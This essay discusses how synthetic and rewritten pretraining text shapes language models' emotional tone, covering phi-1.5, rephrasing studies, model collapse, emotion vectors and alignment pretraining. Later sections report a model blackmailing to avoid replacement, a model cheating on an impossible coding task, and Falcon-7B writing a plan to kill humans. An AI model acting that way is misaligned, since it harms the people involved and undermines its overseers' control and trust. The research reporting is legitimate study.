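Trait directions like those of Moskvoretskii and colleagues also make questionnaires unnecessary. For the 11 Llama variants, though, it would have been enough to generate a few thousand unprompted passages from each and label the emotions in them. If the variant trained on classic books wrote about grief more often than the one trained on court documents, that would be direct evidence of a change in default tone.

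## phi-1.5: a base model trained on synthetic textbooks

If a base model's default tone follows the mix of emotions in its training data, a model trained almost entirely on lessons should sound like a teacher. The clearest early case is phi-1.5, which Microsoft released in 2023 without any post-training.

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a corpus in two parts. The larger part was about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic textbook data, seeded with 20,000 topics in subjects including science, daily activities and theory of mind (the understanding that other people have their own thoughts and feelings). The other part was seven billion tokens from the training data of phi-1, an earlier model for writing Python code. Six billion of those tokens were filtered code, the only part of the corpus that wasn't synthetic.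 Human prose still had some indirect influence, because the prompts for the generator model included samples of web text to make its output more varied.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 probably generated phi-1.5's synthetic text. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), which omits some details as proprietary, reports that GPT-3.5 generated the synthetic text for phi-1. Microsoft's *phi-2* model card also lists GPT-3.5 as the generator for phi-2, a later model that reused phi-1.5's data sources.

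To find out what web text contributes, Li, Bubeck and colleagues trained two more models with the same architecture. They trained phi-1.5-web-only on 95 billion tokens of filtered web pages and code, with no synthetic text. They trained phi-1.5-web for 300 billion tokens, twice as long as phi-1.5, on a mix of roughly 40% filtered web data, 40% new synthetic text and 20% phi-1 code. Phi-1.5 and phi-1.5-web were therefore each trained on about 120 billion tokens of the new synthetic text, counting repeats, so comparing them shows what happens when a developer adds web text without reducing the synthetic text. But the web pages were only the 15% or so of their source collection that had passed a filter for "textbook quality", so none of the three models was trained on the ordinary web.

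### How phi-1.5 writes about feelings

Li, Bubeck and colleagues gave three models the same unfinished sentence. The speaker imagines being an AI that has just become self-aware after years of taking orders, and the sentence breaks off at "the first thing I'd do is". Falcon-7B, a model trained on web text, continued with a plan to kill all the humans, starting with those "most responsible for my existence". Meta's Llama2-7B wrote about trying to figure out "what the hell I was". Both then kept repeating their last sentence. phi-1.5 wrote several paragraphs about understanding human motives, including a definition of theory of mind.

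Falcon-7B's passage contains no emotion words and is written like a to-do list. A reader can infer hatred from the plan, but the wording doesn't express it. Llama2-7B's mild oath expresses bewilderment. phi-1.5's passage repeatedly mentions feelings, desires and empathy, but it explains them rather than expressing them. Halfway through, the speaker remembers obeying an order that badly harmed someone. The passage follows this with a lesson about "the importance of theory of mind in AI", where a novelist might have put guilt or horror. By the last paragraph, the first-person speaker has disappeared and AI has become "a tool".

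Li, Bubeck and colleagues attribute the web-trained models' answers to science-fiction clichés. If they are right, Falcon-7B's answer reflects the stories people tell about AI and is weak evidence of how the model would portray an angry neighbour.

In another sample, the prompt is about a man called Sebastien who feels gloomy on a rainy July day in London. phi-1.5 described his mood for a couple of sentences in stock phrases such as "dampened his spirits", then moved on to his successful career, the landmarks he planned to visit, and fish and chips. It ended with the moral that "there's always something to look forward to". The continuation names the gloom but doesn't show it in Sebastien's behavior, for example by having him snap at a waiter or go back to bed. This may be partly because the prompt had already named the feeling.

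Li, Bubeck and colleagues printed this sample to show that the model could write a continuation consistent with the rain. Early versions had ignored the weather and written about playing basketball in the park. This means the developers had used the prompt to check their progress, so the final continuation is probably better than a typical one.

A pair of product reviews comes closest to testing the range of tones phi-1.5 can produce, because the complaint is the same and only the requested manner changes. The "very polite" review calls a video game "a terrible experience", and the rude one calls it "a waste of time and money". The two differ little in tone, and the rude review is inconsistent about whose laptop the game damaged. But since the polite review isn't polite either, the problem may be that phi-1.5 follows instructions poorly, as base models often do, rather than that it can't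 write angrily.

phi-1.5 isn't emotionally flat. In a sample conversation in Microsoft's *phi-1_5* model card, a student who can't concentrate gets study tips from two friends, followed by the reassurance that "we're here to support each other". A sample social media post about gravitational waves invites everyone to celebrate. Encouragement and enthusiasm appear in the wording itself in these samples, while gloom gets a mention and rudeness hardly registers. On this evidence, phi-1.5's default tone is closer to cheerful than neutral.

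That evidence is a handful of passages. The developers chose which prompts and completions to print, and they don't say how many others they generated. The passages therefore show that phi-1.5 can write like a motivational textbook, but not how often it does.

### Toxicity counts

Li, Bubeck and colleagues also wrote 86 prompts to provoke bad behaviour and graded the responses by hand. When a prompt begins by calling some group of people inferior, a base model has to continue the text and can't simply decline, as an assistant can.

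| Model | Passed | Failed | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 47 | 34 | 4 |
| Llama2-7B | 19 | 54 | 13 |
| Falcon-7B | 19 | 50 | 17 |

phi-1.5 failed 40% of the prompts, compared with 63% for Llama2-7B and 58% for Falcon-7B. The gap grows if we leave out the prompts each model misunderstood, with phi-1.5 failing 42% of the rest, Llama2-7B 74% and Falcon-7B 72%. The counts for phi-1.5 add up to 85, so one prompt is unaccounted for. For the other two models, Li, Bubeck and colleagues count the failures and misunderstandings but put the passes only at below 20. Subtraction gives 19 for each.

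These differences are probably too large to be chance. But the developers wrote the prompts and graded their own model, and they don't say the grading was blind. They also give no counts for phi-1.5-web or phi-1.5-web-only, which would have been fairer comparisons than two models five times phi-1.5's size.

The developers also used 6,541 ToxiGen statements about 13 demographic groups. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model assigns toxic sentences a lower probability relative to harmless ones. A chart in Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* gives phi-1.5 the best score for all 13 groups, with phi-2 second and Llama-7B last. Because phi-2's corpus included filtered web pages, its middle rank fits the idea that web text makes a model more toxic, but phi-2 also has twice as many parameters as phi-1.5, and Microsoft trained it on about nine times as many tokens.

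Both tests are about hostility, so they are weak evidence of how phi-1.5 writes about jealousy or panic.

### Social questions

The social reasoning results do include the comparison models. The table gives their scores on Social IQa, where guessing would get 33%, and on HellaSwag.

| Model | Training text | Social IQa | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | Synthetic text and code | 52.6% | 47.6% |
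| phi-1.5-web | Synthetic text, filtered web pages and code | 53.0% | 48.4% |
| phi-1.5-web-only | Filtered web pages and code | 41.4% | 47.8% |
| Falcon-RW-1.3B | The full collection of those web pages | 40.5% | 46.6% |
| Falcon-7B | Web text | 45.2% | 54.2% |
| Llama2-7B | Web text | 48.0% | 57.1% |

phi-1.5 scored 11 points higher on Social IQa than phi-1.5-web-only, and combining web text with the lessons made almost no further difference. This is a much larger effect than in the experiments with quality filters and text types, where scores on this test moved by about three points at most. On HellaSwag, all three phi models scored about the same.

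The simplest explanation is that the model learned the subject directly from its corpus, which contained lessons on theory of mind and daily life. Goedecke gives a less flattering one in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, arguing that a developer generating its own training text would be foolish not to include text that resembles the benchmarks. He has no inside knowledge of Microsoft's process. Microsoft Research acknowledges that public benchmarks can leak into training data and points to a thorough check for leaks, but that check was for phi-1, the coding model.

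If the gain is real, phi-1.5 answers questions about people's feelings better than web-trained models several times its size, but in the printed samples it lectures about feelings more than it expresses them. Its ability to recognize emotion would then have improved without a matching improvement in the range of emotional registers it can write in. It may also recognize emotion only in tidy prose. Microsoft warns that slang and informal English might confuse phi-1.5, and people often write that way when they are upset.

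### Why phi-1.5 sounds like a textbook

Li, Bubeck and colleagues credit the absence of web text for the improvement in toxicity, which is plausible because a model can hardly learn slurs from lessons that don't contain them. It explains the lecture on theory of mind less convincingly. phi-1.5-web was trained on the same amount of synthetic text plus a great deal of web text. If it gave a similar lecture, the synthetic lessons would matter more than the lack of web text, but Li, Bubeck and colleagues print no completions from it.

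The choice of training topics probably explains some of the content of phi-1.5's answer. The developers included theory of mind in the corpus, and it came up in the model's response to a prompt to imagine an AI waking up. If the corpus had been full of lessons on mourning customs or the poetry of the First World War, the answer might have been different. The topics don't explain the answer's tone, however, since writing about theory of mind can also be bitter.

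The manner may come from GPT-3.5. OpenAI had post-trained its GPT-3.5 models to be helpful and inoffensive, and a model that learns to predict their text also learns to imitate that tone. Describing phi-1.5 as having "no post-training" is therefore slightly misleading, because it probably learned from billions of tokens written by an assistant, even though nobody trained it to be one. The textbook format is another possible source. Microsoft blames it for phi-2's tendency to keep writing after answering a question, which the model card describes as "textbook-like responses". Either source could explain a cheerful moral at the end of a story about rain.

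Small size could also contribute, since a small model may produce stock phrases where a larger one would write something more specific. But size alone is unlikely to produce a lecture. phi-1.5-web-only is the same size as phi-1.5, so its completion of the self-awareness prompt would have helped separate the effect of size from that of the training data.

Microsoft could separate most of these causes by sampling a few hundred continuations of the same emotional openings from each of the three models and having readers mark whether each passage names, expresses or explains the feeling. It would need a fourth model to distinguish the effect of the textbook format from that of GPT-3.5's style. That model would be trained on diaries, letters and arguments written by GPT-3.5 on the same 20,000 topics. If its continuation also had Sebastien feeling better within a paragraph, GPT-3.5's style would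 be the more likely cause.

### Later models trained on synthetic text

Synthetic text also makes up most of the training data for phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe 50 types of synthetic dataset, totalling about 400 billion tokens. They rewrote facts from web forums in the style of a chatbot so that the model would recall them more easily in chats. A model also criticised and revised its own synthetic drafts, using guidelines that covered reasoning and factual accuracy but not how convincingly the text expressed emotion.

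Abdin and colleagues noticed that their filters for human-written web pages favoured scientific and technical vocabulary, so they built a separate process to add more writing on art, history, travel, culture and entertainment. This could have widened phi-4's emotional range, but most of their published tests cover exams, mathematics and code. They also post-trained phi-4, so the finished assistant's tone would not show the effect of the pretraining data.

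No independent test of phi-1.5's emotional writing seems to exist. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and LLMs* (Ismayilzada, 2024) comes fairly close. It uses short stories from 61 people and 51 models, including some from the Phi family. Each story had to include three given words, and one set was "gloom", "payment" and "exist". But the study is about creativity, and a story's creativity doesn't establish its emotional tone.

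*SYNTH* (2025), which appeared in November, takes phi-1.5's approach further. It presents two small models, Baguettotron and Monad (only 56 million parameters), trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens of exclusively synthetic text. The text was developed from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, so even the creative writing started from an encyclopedia. The developers added variety through random constraints, such as writing without the letter "e". This should produce unusual vocabulary, but it doesn't specify a mood. The developers tested the models on general knowledge, arithmetic and retrieval, and reported no results for creative or emotional writing. The corpus also contains conversations and worked answers to questions, so the models learned an assistant's manner during pretraining.

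Outsiders often have to guess what larger models were trained on. When OpenAI released its open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, Goedecke bet that they were essentially Phi models, because they did well on benchmarks but seemed weak on popular culture, and because Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the Phi project, had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI. He also thought synthetic data would appeal to OpenAI because it couldn't withdraw an open model after release. OpenAI describes the pretraining data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content. That description fits filtered human writing as well as it fits synthetic text.

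## Rewriting web text with a language model

The generator model behind phi-1.5 started from a list of topics. In what researchers call rephrasing, a generator instead starts from a human-written web page and restates it as an encyclopedia entry, a set of questions and answers, or a tutorial.

Abdin and colleagues rewrote facts from forum posts for phi-4 because the posts differ in style from an assistant's chats, so a model trained on a fact only in forum posts will give it a low probability in a chat. They also argue that generated text is easier to learn from because a language model produced each token from the ones before it, whereas a person might write the answer to a maths problem before the steps.

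If a model associates facts with the style of the text it learned them from, it should do the same with insults. An insult that occurs only in forum posts should then already be unlikely in a chat. Replacing the posts with polite versions would therefore make the model's chats only slightly more polite, but it would remove examples of how furious people write.

### A post before and after

In this invented example, someone writes on a forum:

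> My dad died in that bloody hospital on Tuesday and I am SO angry. Nine hours on a trolley in a corridor. Nine! He kept asking when the doctor was coming and I kept saying soon, Dad, soon. If you work there, I hope you're damn proud of yourselves.

A generator model asked for an encyclopedic version might produce this:

> A man died at a hospital on a Tuesday after waiting nine hours on a trolley in a corridor. He repeatedly asked when a doctor would arrive, and his child told him it would be soon. The child later expressed anger towards the hospital's staff.

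The rewrite keeps the facts and the name of the emotion. It drops the first person, the capitalised "SO", the repeated "nine", both swear words and the accusing "you" addressed to any staff reading. A word list would detect anger in both versions, even though the rewrite no longer sounds angry.

The grief disappears more completely. The writer never names it, so the generator has no word for it to carry over. The grief comes through in "soon, Dad, soon", and the rewrite keeps only the information in that phrase. Rewriting may be especially likely to remove emotions that people show without naming.

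Other formats leave even less room for feeling. A tutorial might explain how to complain about a hospital, and a maths problem might involve working out when a patient who arrived at noon and waited nine hours saw a doctor. A careful generator with a different prompt could preserve much more, so the example illustrates a risk, not a typical result. The tea review that Qwen rewrote lost its reviewer's voice in much the same way, and its educational-quality score rose.

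### Why developers rewrite anyway

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of rephrasing text. For each format, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half from rewritten text and half from human text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5. The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Scores varied by up to about half a point between runs with different random seeds.

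| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| FAQs | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Human web text only (DCLM) | 13.77 |
| Continuations in the page's own style | 13.73 |
| Rewrites in the original author's voice | 13.72 |
| Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.14 |
| High-scoring FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |

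The encyclopedic style did no better than the two formats that seem most likely to preserve a writer's manner. Rewrites in the author's voice reached 14.58 when the generator had four billion parameters instead of one billion. A developer could therefore choose a human voice over an encyclopedic one without lowering scores on these benchmarks. But maths problems and tables scored higher still, at least with small generators, and neither format has much of a voice. FinePhrase, the 486-billion-token dataset that Niklaus and colleagues released, consists entirely of maths problems, tables, FAQs and tutorials.

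Rewriting also uses pages that a quality classifier would reject. When Niklaus and colleagues turned pages with scores of 0 or 1 into tutorials and mixed them with high-scoring human pages, the average was 12.99, compared with 11.82 for the high-scoring pages alone. Blogs and product reviews could return to the corpus this way, but as tutorials.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1,000 models by their loss on varied human text, which is a closer proxy for emotional register than benchmark scores are. The human-written training text came from unfiltered Common Crawl. For the synthetic data, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote web pages in a clear, Wikipedia-like style or as questions and answers, and also wrote new textbook chapters. The researchers measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 kinds of English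 text from the Pile.

Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web pages, but a mix of one third rewritten text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the training budget was large. Textbooks did worse, with a notably higher loss than web pages when used alone. In a 1-billion-parameter model, a corpus that was two thirds textbooks also did worse than web pages alone. A corpus that was one third textbooks did better than web pages alone, but only after about 20 billion tokens of training.

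In a finer search, Kang and colleagues found that the share of Wikipedia-style text that gave the lowest loss was consistently around 30%. Niklaus and colleagues got their best benchmark scores with 60% to 80% synthetic text. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different human text, generators and formats. The difference in measures matters most for emotional register, because a developer who chooses a data mix by benchmark scores may end up with far less human writing than one who chooses by loss.

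A simple formula shows how much the share matters. Let h be the share of human text that expresses anger, g the share of synthetic text that does, and s the synthetic share of the corpus. The share of the whole corpus that expresses anger is

A = (1 − s)h + sg

In an invented example where h is 1% and g is 0.1%, A is 0.73% with 30% synthetic text and 0.37% with 70%. The reduction at 30% is fairly mild, much smaller than the one from the invented filter that kept angry pages at a quarter of the rate of neutral ones. The choice of human text also matters. If it consists of pages that already passed an educational classifier, h may be very low before any rewriting begins.

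### Emotions in machine-written text

The value of g depends on the emotions that generator models put into text. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, compared the opening paragraphs of 13,371 New York Times articles from late 2023 and early 2024 with machine-written ones. They gave six models each article's headline and first three words, then ran an emotion classifier on the human and machine paragraphs. The table gives the percentage of paragraphs with each label, with a simple average for the models.

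| Emotion | Human | Average of six models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.2% | 54.6% | 53.7–56.6% |
| Fear | 10.8% | 8.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Disgust | 9.4% | 7.7% | 7.2–8.3% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 9.4% | 8.8–9.7% |
| Joy | 8.3% | 9.2% | 8.5–9.8% |
| Anger | 8.0% | 7.2% | 6.1–7.7% |
| Surprise | 2.9% | 3.2% | 2.7–3.5% |

Both kinds of text were mostly neutral, and the differences were modest. The models' text contained about a fifth less fear and disgust than the journalists' text, and about a tenth more joy, but also about a tenth more sadness. It seems to have covered fewer threatening and repellent subjects, or at least described them in less threatening ways.

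Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that removing toxic text from the LLaMA models' training data might be one cause. That would fit the evidence from toxicity filters, but the researchers didn't vary the training data, and a simpler explanation is possible. The journalists knew what had happened, while the models had to guess from a headline. When a headline only hints at danger, a model has less frightening material to work with.

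All six were base models, whereas developers usually rephrase text with post-trained ones. A model that rephrases a page is also given the whole page as input. These percentages therefore roughly indicate what models write on their own, but they are a poor guide to how much fear remains when a model rephrases a frightening page.

Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek. He asked each for 1,000 English tweets on each of ten "emotions", a list that included irony and sarcasm, and told them not to name the emotion. A classifier trained on human tweets scored an F1 of 0.77 on other human tweets but only 0.18 on the machine-written ones. A classifier trained on machine text scored 0.77 on machine text and 0.21 on human text.

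Alsadhan concludes that models signal emotion differently from people. This is probably true to some extent, but much of the gap may come from the rule against naming the emotion, which the people who wrote the human tweets didn't have to follow. If the classifier had learned to rely on words such as "furious", it would have missed every machine-written tweet that followed the rule.

He also scored tone with a word-counting program, on which low values are negative and high ones positive. Angry human tweets scored 1, while GPT-4o's scored 93 and DeepSeek's 94. The measure seems unstable on short texts, since many of the scores in the study sit at 1 or 99, the ends of the scale. The program could also be counting the positive words in sarcastic complaints such as "Great, another delay". Machine-written anger may well rely more on sarcasm than human anger does, but a word count can't establish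 that.

In the Arabic half of the study, which concerns personality rather than emotion, adding machine-written text to the training data raised a classifier's F1 score on human writing from 0.45 to 0.66. In the English emotion task, it lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.71. Alsadhan attributes the difference to the scarcity of Arabic data (he had only 1,335 human texts), so the results provide little evidence about whether models express themselves more naturally in Arabic.

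### What happens after several rounds

Machine-written text on the web will end up in later training corpora, and later models may rewrite it again. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) simulated this with a 350-million-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on human stories, had it write new ones, fine-tuned a fresh copy on those, and repeated the process until they had six generations. They did the same with news summaries and scientific abstracts.

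In the human stories, 70.6% of three-word sequences were distinct. That share fell to 44.2% in stories by the first model, which had trained only on human stories, and to 38.6% by the sixth generation. Most of the loss therefore came before any model had trained on synthetic text. Variety of sentence structure fell mostly in later generations, from 4.84 on the researchers' scale to 4.23 in the first generation and 1.96 by the sixth.

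Variety of meaning hardly changed, falling from 43.7 to 42.5. Guo and colleagues conclude that synthetic training data affects diversity of form more than diversity of content. If this carries over to emotion, later generations of models might write about bereavement as often as before but in fewer ways.

They also conclude that creative tasks suffer most, though this depends on the measure. Vocabulary shrank most in stories, but three-word sequences lost more variety in scientific abstracts. The experiment used fine-tuning instead of pretraining, and the settings for generating text favoured likely words, which by itself makes text more uniform.

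Pretraining experiments show a similar loss in the ability to predict human writing. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures of human and synthetic text. The table gives perplexity for three of these mixtures.

| Test text | Least synthetic text | Second most | Most synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company emails | 23.5 | 30.3 | 67.0 |
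| Technology forum | 32.5 | 40.4 | 88.0 |
| Film subtitles | 28.1 | 34.2 | 57.8 |
| Older books | 16.9 | 22.8 | 50.1 |
| Wikipedia | 24.3 | 30.7 | 46.1 |
| Research papers | 22.3 | 24.4 | 35.6 |

Prediction worsened more on emails, forum posts and older books than on Wikipedia or research papers. Like the FineWeb-Edu model's losses on Reddit and Twitter, this may indicate a narrower emotional range, though slang and formatting may explain part of it. The damage was far smaller in the mixture with the second most synthetic text, which suggests that even a minority of human writing prevents much of it.

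Guo and colleagues found less benefit from mixing. Adding fresh human stories in each round only slightly slowed the decline in diversity. Filtering out the 20% of synthetic stories with the least acceptable grammar sped up the decline, presumably because this removed inventive sentences that had been scored as odd.

### Keeping more of the emotion

Three questions connect a generator to the emotional register of a new model: which emotions the generator tends to write, which emotions survive when it rewrites a page, and which emotions a model trained on the rewrites expresses. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues and Alsadhan tested the first. Alsadhan also put tweets through a paraphrasing tool, but only to see whether a classifier could still detect machine authorship. Kang and colleagues and Niklaus and colleagues trained models on rewritten text but did not measure emotion in either the text or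 the models. Testing the second question would take only a few hundred emotional posts, their rewrites and some readers to compare them.

Mixing in human text is the best-supported precaution. Niklaus and colleagues found that every rewriting format did better when mixed with human text than alone. The average score for tutorials rose from 12.32 to 14.30, and most of the gain across formats came from tests of everyday common sense. A developer who also cares about emotional range should choose varied human text and, when a post with a strong voice is rewritten, keep the original too. The model could then learn from the anger in the hospital post as well as the facts in its rewrite.

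Varying the prompts should help too. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 maths problems from each of two generators. Qwen 3 followed the required format every time, but 115 of its outputs began with identical text. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, but no opening appeared more than three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still scored about two points higher on average across the four structured formats. Variety may not be the whole explanation, because SmolLM2's training had included rewriting tasks, but a generator clearly doesn't need to follow a template strictly. A developer could ask for letters, complaints and eulogies as well as tutorials, and tell the generator to keep the original's grammatical person, addressee and strength of feeling.

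Zhu and colleagues propose a lighter kind of rewriting that leaves most of a human text unchanged and replaces only tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. They report better performance in pretraining and fine-tuning, and prove for a simplified model that the error stays bounded over repeated rounds. Such editing would probably keep an unexpected word in a eulogy but might replace an ordinary "I" or "so".

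A better prompt can't fully correct a generator's stylistic tendencies. If a generator writes every complaint sarcastically, asking it for 50 kinds of complaint will produce 50 kinds of sarcastic complaint. Openly furious complaints like the hospital post would have to come from text written by people.

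## Adding text that shows the desired character

Developers who filter or rewrite their training text mostly affect its emotional mix by accident. They could also change it on purpose, by adding text in which someone behaves the way they want the model to. Anthropic proposed this for emotion in April 2026, at the end of its study of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Emotion vectors and where they come from

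Anthropic's researchers extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Sonnet 4.5's activations, using the story-based method that Hollowell later repeated on Gemma. Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories itself, 12 for each emotion on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged its activations over each story starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

These emotion vectors respond to more than emotion words. In one test, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

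The vectors also affect what the model does. Anthropic put an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in fictional scenarios where it was about to be replaced and could blackmail someone to prevent it. The model used blackmail 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. But steering away from "nervous" also raised it, as if the model had lost some useful hesitation. A developer who added stories about fearless people might get a more reckless model.

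According to Anthropic, the model inherits these vectors from pretraining, and post-training changes how they activate. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

Work on open models supports the claim about inheritance. The main direction of variation among the emotion vectors accounts for 26.7% of the variance in Hollowell's base Gemma model and about 27% in Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) examined two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main direction's correlation with pleasantness reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 for Claude. Gemma represented pleasantness mostly in its early layers, while Apertus did so only from the middle layers onwards.

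Given this agreement, a small amount of added training text probably won't change how a model arranges emotions. Different developers trained these models on different corpora, yet all the models placed pleasant emotions at one end and unpleasant ones at the other. Part of this arrangement seems to come from word meanings alone. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the model uses any context. Added text could more plausibly change which situations activate which emotion, and for which character.

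### The proposal

Anthropic suggests including examples of healthy emotional regulation in pretraining data, such as resilience under pressure, composed empathy, and warmth with appropriate boundaries. Its study didn't test this, because the experiments changed a finished model's activations rather than its training text. No other published experiment seems to have tested the proposal directly.

The study found that the emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, not a lasting mood. During an impossible coding task, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. Resilience shows in what happens between a failure and the next attempt, so the added text would need to include setbacks and show how someone regains their calm after them. Uniformly calm prose wouldn't show this.

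Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made the closest attempt in *Teaching Claude Why*. After ordinary pretraining had finished, they trained models on synthetic stories and other documents written to resemble pretraining text. The stories showed AI systems acting in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants. A large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail.

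According to a blog post, *teaching claude why the buried finding*, Anthropic designed the stories to show "good mental health", including equanimity and healthy boundaries. If so, they closely match the proposal. But the AI systems in the stories also behave ethically, and that alone could explain the drop in blackmail. A blackmail rate is also weak evidence of whether a model's prose has become warmer or calmer.

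### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* provide more evidence about pretraining itself, because the researchers trained models from the start and varied only the text about AI. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. One corpus also contained about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. For another corpus, they removed most discussion of AI using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the web text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap.

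Each question had two options, and the table shows how often each model chose the misbehaving one. There were about 2,800 synthetic documents for each scenario in the "matched" questions and none for the scenarios in the "held-out" questions.

| Corpus | Base model, matched | Base model, held-out | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
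| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered, good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Text about AI removed, good conduct added | 4% | 4% | 16% | 13% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and more of the benefit survived. On the matched questions, *Alignment Pretraining* gives filtering an advantage of 14 percentage points in the base model but only four after post-training. For the added documents, the advantage fell from 36 points to 22. Filtering as well as adding made little difference in the end, so a developer could apparently leave the unpleasant text in. (The researchers connect this with the finding that toxic text can make a model easier to control later.)

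With the added text, the post-trained model's average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45%, and its score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. There was only one run of each kind, so part of these drops could be due to chance.

The personality results give less reason to think this method can change emotional register. The researchers gave the base models a multiple-choice test of the Big Five traits, including neuroticism, and found minimal differences between models trained on different corpora. Filtering changed little, apart from moving the answers closer to random guessing. The documents about good conduct lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, two of the Dark Triad traits, but post-training erased most of the differences between models.

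Questionnaires are a poor measure of a base model's prose, so this null result doesn't prove that the models' tone stayed the same. But it fits the researchers' explanation that documents about high-stakes decisions have a fairly narrow effect. For example, a model can learn that an AI system doesn't sabotage its successor without learning how one responds to an insult.

### Stories, articles and a character's own voice

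Emotional regulation is easiest to show in a story, but stories did badly in *Alignment Pretraining*. The researchers rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind and dependable AI (giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion, for example) and added about 880 million tokens of them near the end of base training. The resulting models misbehaved much more often than models trained on the direct documents about AI conduct. The researchers suggest that novels are mostly plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply lessons from gentle fiction to high-stakes choices. The direct documents also resembled the test questions more closely.

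Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, but they used much larger models and built the stories around a detailed description of the desired character. Their results suggest that fiction can work, though they don't establish which of these differences matters.

The documents that worked best in *Alignment Pretraining* were often short, dense articles about how an AI system behaves. This format creates a difficulty for emotion in particular, because an article explaining that a good assistant stays patient with an angry customer doesn't itself sound patient. A model trained on thousands of such articles might learn to describe its own composure, much as phi-1.5 learned to lecture on theory of mind.

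In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a different format. They had a Qwen model write first-person comments on web pages, in the voice of an assistant that follows a constitution. Each comment judged the preceding text by the constitution's principles and came after a special token that marked the change of speaker. The researchers inserted comments into about 10% of the documents. By token count, half of this text came from pages that a safety classifier had rated harmful, and half from harmless pages. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

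The researchers first trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then models with three billion parameters on 500 billion. At each size, one comparison model was trained without the comments, another learned nothing from the harmful pages, and a third was given the comments only near the end of pretraining. All the models then received the same post-training on conversations in the same reflective voice.

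At 1.7 billion parameters, the comments improved adherence to the constitution but hardly changed the models' choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. The model that saw comments from the start chose the risky option only about two percentage points less often than the model without them. At three billion parameters, the difference grew to 18 points. Neither filtering nor showing the comments only near the end of training gave this improvement. Late comments were enough, however, to make the models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

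The growth is promising, but model size and training length increased together, so it isn't clear which one mattered. The researchers also scored these choices by the probability the model gave each option, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The scores therefore don't measure how the model would write about the choice.

Minder and colleagues also tested several variations at the smaller size. When they replaced the first-person comments with third-person ones, or with summaries of the page, the models followed the constitution little better than the model without comments, so the character's own voice seems to matter. Whether the character appears in the finished assistant also depends on post-training, since the gain on moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the voice of the comments. If the same holds for emotion, a developer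 who adds a warm character during pretraining and then post-trains on brisk, impersonal answers may get a brisk, impersonal assistant.

The format could suit emotional text well because it leaves the original page in the corpus. In the invented forum post about a father who died after nine hours on a hospital trolley, the child's angry words would stay as written. The added comment might be, "I'd want to say how sorry I am before I said anything about how to complain." The model would still learn how angry people write, and would also learn how the assistant responds to them. Such comments could change the model's default tone while preserving the range of tones it can produce. Rewriting the post as an encyclopedia entry could not do both.

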